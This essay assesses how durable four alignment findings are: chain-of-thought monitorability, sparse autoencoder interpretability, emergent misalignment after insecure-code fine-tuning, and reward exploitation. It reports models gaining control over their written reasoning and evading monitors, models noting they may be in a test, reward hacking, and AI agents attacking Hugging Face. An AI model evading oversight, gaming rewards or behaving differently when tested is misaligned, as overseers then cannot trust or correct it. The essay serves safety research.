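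*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. One is that transformers need to write to solve hard problems. Each token passes up through a fixed number of layers, and the model can get a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing it as a token. If a model had 100 layers and each could do one step of a calculation, it could do 100 steps without writing anything. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would have to pass through the text at least nine times.

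The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable and warn that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, so the reasoning may be less misleading than these figures suggest.

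Monitoring written reasoning depends on four features of current models:

- They can't do long calculations without writing.
- They write in language that people can understand.
- Their developers don't train the reasoning itself to look good.
- They have little control over what their reasoning contains.

Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a "fragile" opportunity because changes in training or architecture could alter the conditions it depends on.

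By late 2026 at least three of the four were changing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so its reasoning still seems readable.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki adds two causes. The first is that better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning. The second is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

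The encouraging finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought held for only about six months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on tests in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers cut their success rate more than tenfold. But an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. The earlier result therefore depended on something about the older models or their training, and outsiders don't know what.

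### Loops in the architecture

Astra also has a new architectural feature, a looped transformer, in which information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. For example, Sebastian Raschka describes an open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model without needing more weights. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* distinguishes this from an LSTM, which loops from one word to the next instead of through its layers. If the 100-layer model in the example above ran its layers ten times, it could do all 1,000 steps without writing anything.

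Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports that OpenAI loops only part of the model. Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Critics worried more that other companies might follow OpenAI and use many more loops. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, which gives companies a reason to do so.

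In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more systematically. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Architecture can therefore matter, even if it mattered little for Astra. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

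These measurements are indirect, though. Inc. Russia notes that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. It adds that a small model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company may have to spend more to get readable reasoning.

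The trend has continued with GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI reports is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions. Exame reports that it missed 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots. But the result shows that written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as help it.

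Monitoring a model's written reasoning works partly because transformers can't do long calculations without writing out steps, and it will become less useful as that limit loosens. The closest historical case is reversing source sentences for translation, which became pointless when attention removed the weakness in recurrent networks that it made up for. Nobody had a reason to preserve that weakness, whereas AI developers could choose to keep their models dependent on written reasoning.

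### Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers also try to find out what a model represents by looking at its internal activity directly. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which found curve detectors in an image network. If x is the list of numbers in one layer, it computes

```
f = ReLU(E·x + b)                 strength of each feature
x̂ = D·f + d                       reconstruction of x
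loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of f)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, the autoencoder learns E, D, b and d, and λ sets how strongly the loss favours using few features.

For example, suppose x is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct x exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The feature strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature. To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

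A sparse autoencoder takes only a list of numbers as input, so the method should work on many kinds of network. In 2024 Junxuan Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer and on Mamba, a recurrent state-space model, and found that most features in one had a similar counterpart in the other. Including the image results, the method has worked on three quite different architectures.

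Related tools carry over too. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues tried three on Mamba and RWKV, another modern recurrent network. One steers a model by adding a vector to its activity, another reads off the model's developing prediction at each layer, and the third probes for the right answer in models trained to give wrong ones. Most of these worked, and the researchers improved some by using the networks' compressed state.

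*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) traced part of the computation a model uses to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It found a layer that stores the names in its recurrent state, in a form that a linear method can read.

Detailed accounts of how a network computes its answers transfer less well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that many methods for transformers don't directly apply to recurrent models, because researchers also have to follow how information changes inside the running state. Researchers often replace a piece of internal activity and see how the output changes to find out what that activity does. In mixture-of-experts models, the replacement may also change which experts the later layers use, and it is hard to separate the effect of that change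 from the effect of the replacement itself.

The most serious setback for sparse autoencoders came from comparisons with simpler methods, not from new architectures. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers that used a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

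Other results that year supported the same conclusion. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 datasets and found that adding ones based on sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, so a high score can't show that a model has learned a concept. Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same Llama model from different random starts, and only about 30% of the features matched.

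The claim that sparse autoencoders beat simple probes at detecting a concept researchers already have in mind is therefore *refuted*, at least for the tasks tested. The results cast much less doubt on using sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of the concept.

Sparse autoencoders depend on access to a model's internal activity and on weights that stay the same long enough to study. They also depend on concepts being roughly linear directions, with only one or a few active at a time. Hybrid models already store some information in recurrent states, which researchers have less experience studying. Looped models use the same layer several times per token, and a feature might mean something different on each pass. If a developer retrains a model every few hours, as Cursor does, the model could gradually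 stop matching an autoencoder trained on an earlier version.

The historical parallel is with word-vector analogies, where comparisons with simpler methods also showed that researchers had overestimated a real effect.

### When narrow training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is the best-known case of emergent misalignment. In the training examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The trained model gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original GPT-4o almost never did, and about 6% of the time on a larger set.

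Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Since the code was the same in the second case, the effect evidently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later work showing that the effect also appears after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model may still refuse a directly harmful request. Researchers produced the effect with a very small change, a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of weights. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, that means 2,000 adjustable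 numbers instead of a million.

The usual explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes it act more like a malicious one. A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model acts like a helpful assistant 99.9% of the time and a malicious one 0.1% of the time, and that the helpful assistant writes insecure code in 5% of cases and the malicious one in 90%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 90/5 = 18, so three examples move them from 999 to 1 against to about 6 to 1 in favour. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning does not actually work this way, and Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples.

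Some direct evidence supports this explanation. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from immoral characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the original model partly determines where the misalignment spreads. They also tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Other researchers have avoided the spread by adding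 a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the spread is a default outcome that developers can prevent.

Emergent misalignment needs a model that has learned about malicious people from human writing, later training that builds on what it learned, and examples in that training that fit both a narrow habit and a bad character. Nearly all large language models still meet the first two conditions, but developers have started to adjust them. OpenAI credits part of Astra's better alignment to changes in its pretraining data. Pachocki describes efforts to base a model's behaviour on the well-behaved part of that data, but warns that hard reinforcement learning can weaken this. These experiments also all used transformers, so there is only indirect evidence that the effect would survive a change of architecture.

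The texture bias of convolutional networks is a close match for emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when Geirhos and colleagues changed the training photographs but kept the architecture. Ordinary photographs let a network learn to classify objects by either texture or shape. Similarly, training on insecure code can teach a pretrained model either to write insecure code or to behave badly in general, and the model tends to learn the broader behavior. If the comparison holds, emergent misalignment will depend more on training data than on architecture.

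### Searching for high scores

Reward exploitation needs only a score that differs from what people want and a process that searches for high scores. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible answers to a task exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets top marks. A program that tries 10 answers and keeps the best has about a 1% chance of finding such an answer, while one that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. The calculation is the same whether the answers come from a transformer, an LSTM or a person guessing at random.

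Exploitation of a flawed score also occurs without gradient descent. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures by keeping the ones that moved fastest, and some got high scores by growing tall and falling over. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues found that training a language model harder against an imperfect reward model at first improved its answers, as judged by a more reliable measure, then made them worse.

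Reward exploitation requires reinforcement learning and an imperfect way of scoring the work, and neither is disappearing. Developers are using more reinforcement learning, and no one has a perfect way to score most of the work they want AI systems to do. How often models exploit rewards can still change. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered more than reward exploitation, but the difference suggests that better training can reduce such behaviour.

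The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points is the best historical comparison, because it showed reward hacking in an earlier kind of system. The finding has already held through the move from small networks trained from scratch to large pretrained transformers.

### A rough calculation

The number of features a finding depends on makes a large difference to how long it might last. Suppose each feature has the same yearly chance p of changing, the features change independently, and the finding fails as soon as one of them changes. Then

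```
chance of lasting = (1 − p)^(number of features × years)
```

If each feature of today's models has a 5% chance of changing each year, a finding that depends on one feature has a 77% chance of lasting five years, and one that depends on four has a 36% chance. The next table gives the five-year figures for other rates.

| Yearly chance that a feature changes | One feature | Two features | Four features |
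|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 4% |

Nobody knows the right rate at which to expect features of today's models to change. Deep learning has had only a few major shifts since 2012, and each changed some features and left others as they were. Gradient descent has lasted through all of them, while models' inability to control their written reasoning began to lessen within months of the study that measured it, so a single rate for both makes little sense. The count of features is also partly arbitrary, because "is a transformer" could be one feature or several.

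The assumption that the changes are independent is also doubtful. A looped architecture lets a model do more without writing and also makes it harder to find features in its layers, so one design decision can affect two findings. If all four changes in the example always happened together, the five-year chance would be 77% instead of 36%. If at most one could happen in any five years, it would be about 10%. Finally, a change may weaken a finding without overturning it. Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, but its reasoning still helps monitors in many tests.

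### When the method outlives the result

Many alignment methods could outlast their results. OpenAI's test of how well models control their reasoning still works, even though its most encouraging result did not hold for Astra. The 20% figure for emergent misalignment applies to one version of GPT-4o, but researchers can repeat the comparison of insecure code, secure code and code for a class on any system they can train. A set of sparse autoencoder features is useless for a model with different weights, but the procedure for finding them worked on Mamba. This is the main support for the argument that researchers can simply repeat their experiments after a shift.

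A new measure from Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* may last for a similar reason. It quantifies how much step-by-step reasoning a system can do without writing anything readable, and researchers can calculate it from the design before training begins. It would apply to looped transformers and other new architectures, though it can't show how much of that capacity a model uses.

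A finding can also remain true after the method used to reach it stops working. People who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents relied heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote out. If such reasoning stops being readable, their conclusions about those agents will still be true, but the next incident would be much harder to investigate.

A method may also still run but gradually stop measuring what it was meant to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test and in about 5% to 24% of the episodes examined from real coding work. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, a good result is weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

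### Which finding is most likely to last?

Reward exploitation is by far the alignment finding that depends least on how today's models are built. It requires the fewest features of a system and has appeared in systems with very different designs. Current training methods also give it more opportunities to occur.

Emergent misalignment probably comes second. It depends on pretraining followed by further training, which is still how nearly everyone builds large models. The comparisons with models trained on secure code, and with models trained on insecure code requested for a class, give good evidence about its cause. The size of the effect is much less likely to hold, since developers can change the data or add a penalty.

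Sparse autoencoders are a close third. They have worked on more architectures than emergent misalignment has been found in, but simpler methods have already outperformed them on some of the tasks that matter for safety. If the claim is only that they can reveal some concepts in most networks, they could reasonably rank second.

Readable reasoning comes last because it depends on the most features of today's models, and most of these are already changing. Developers also have more power to preserve it than any of the other findings. They could limit how much reasoning their models do without writing it down, and OpenAI says it is trying to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. Its success will depend partly on whether its competitors do the same.
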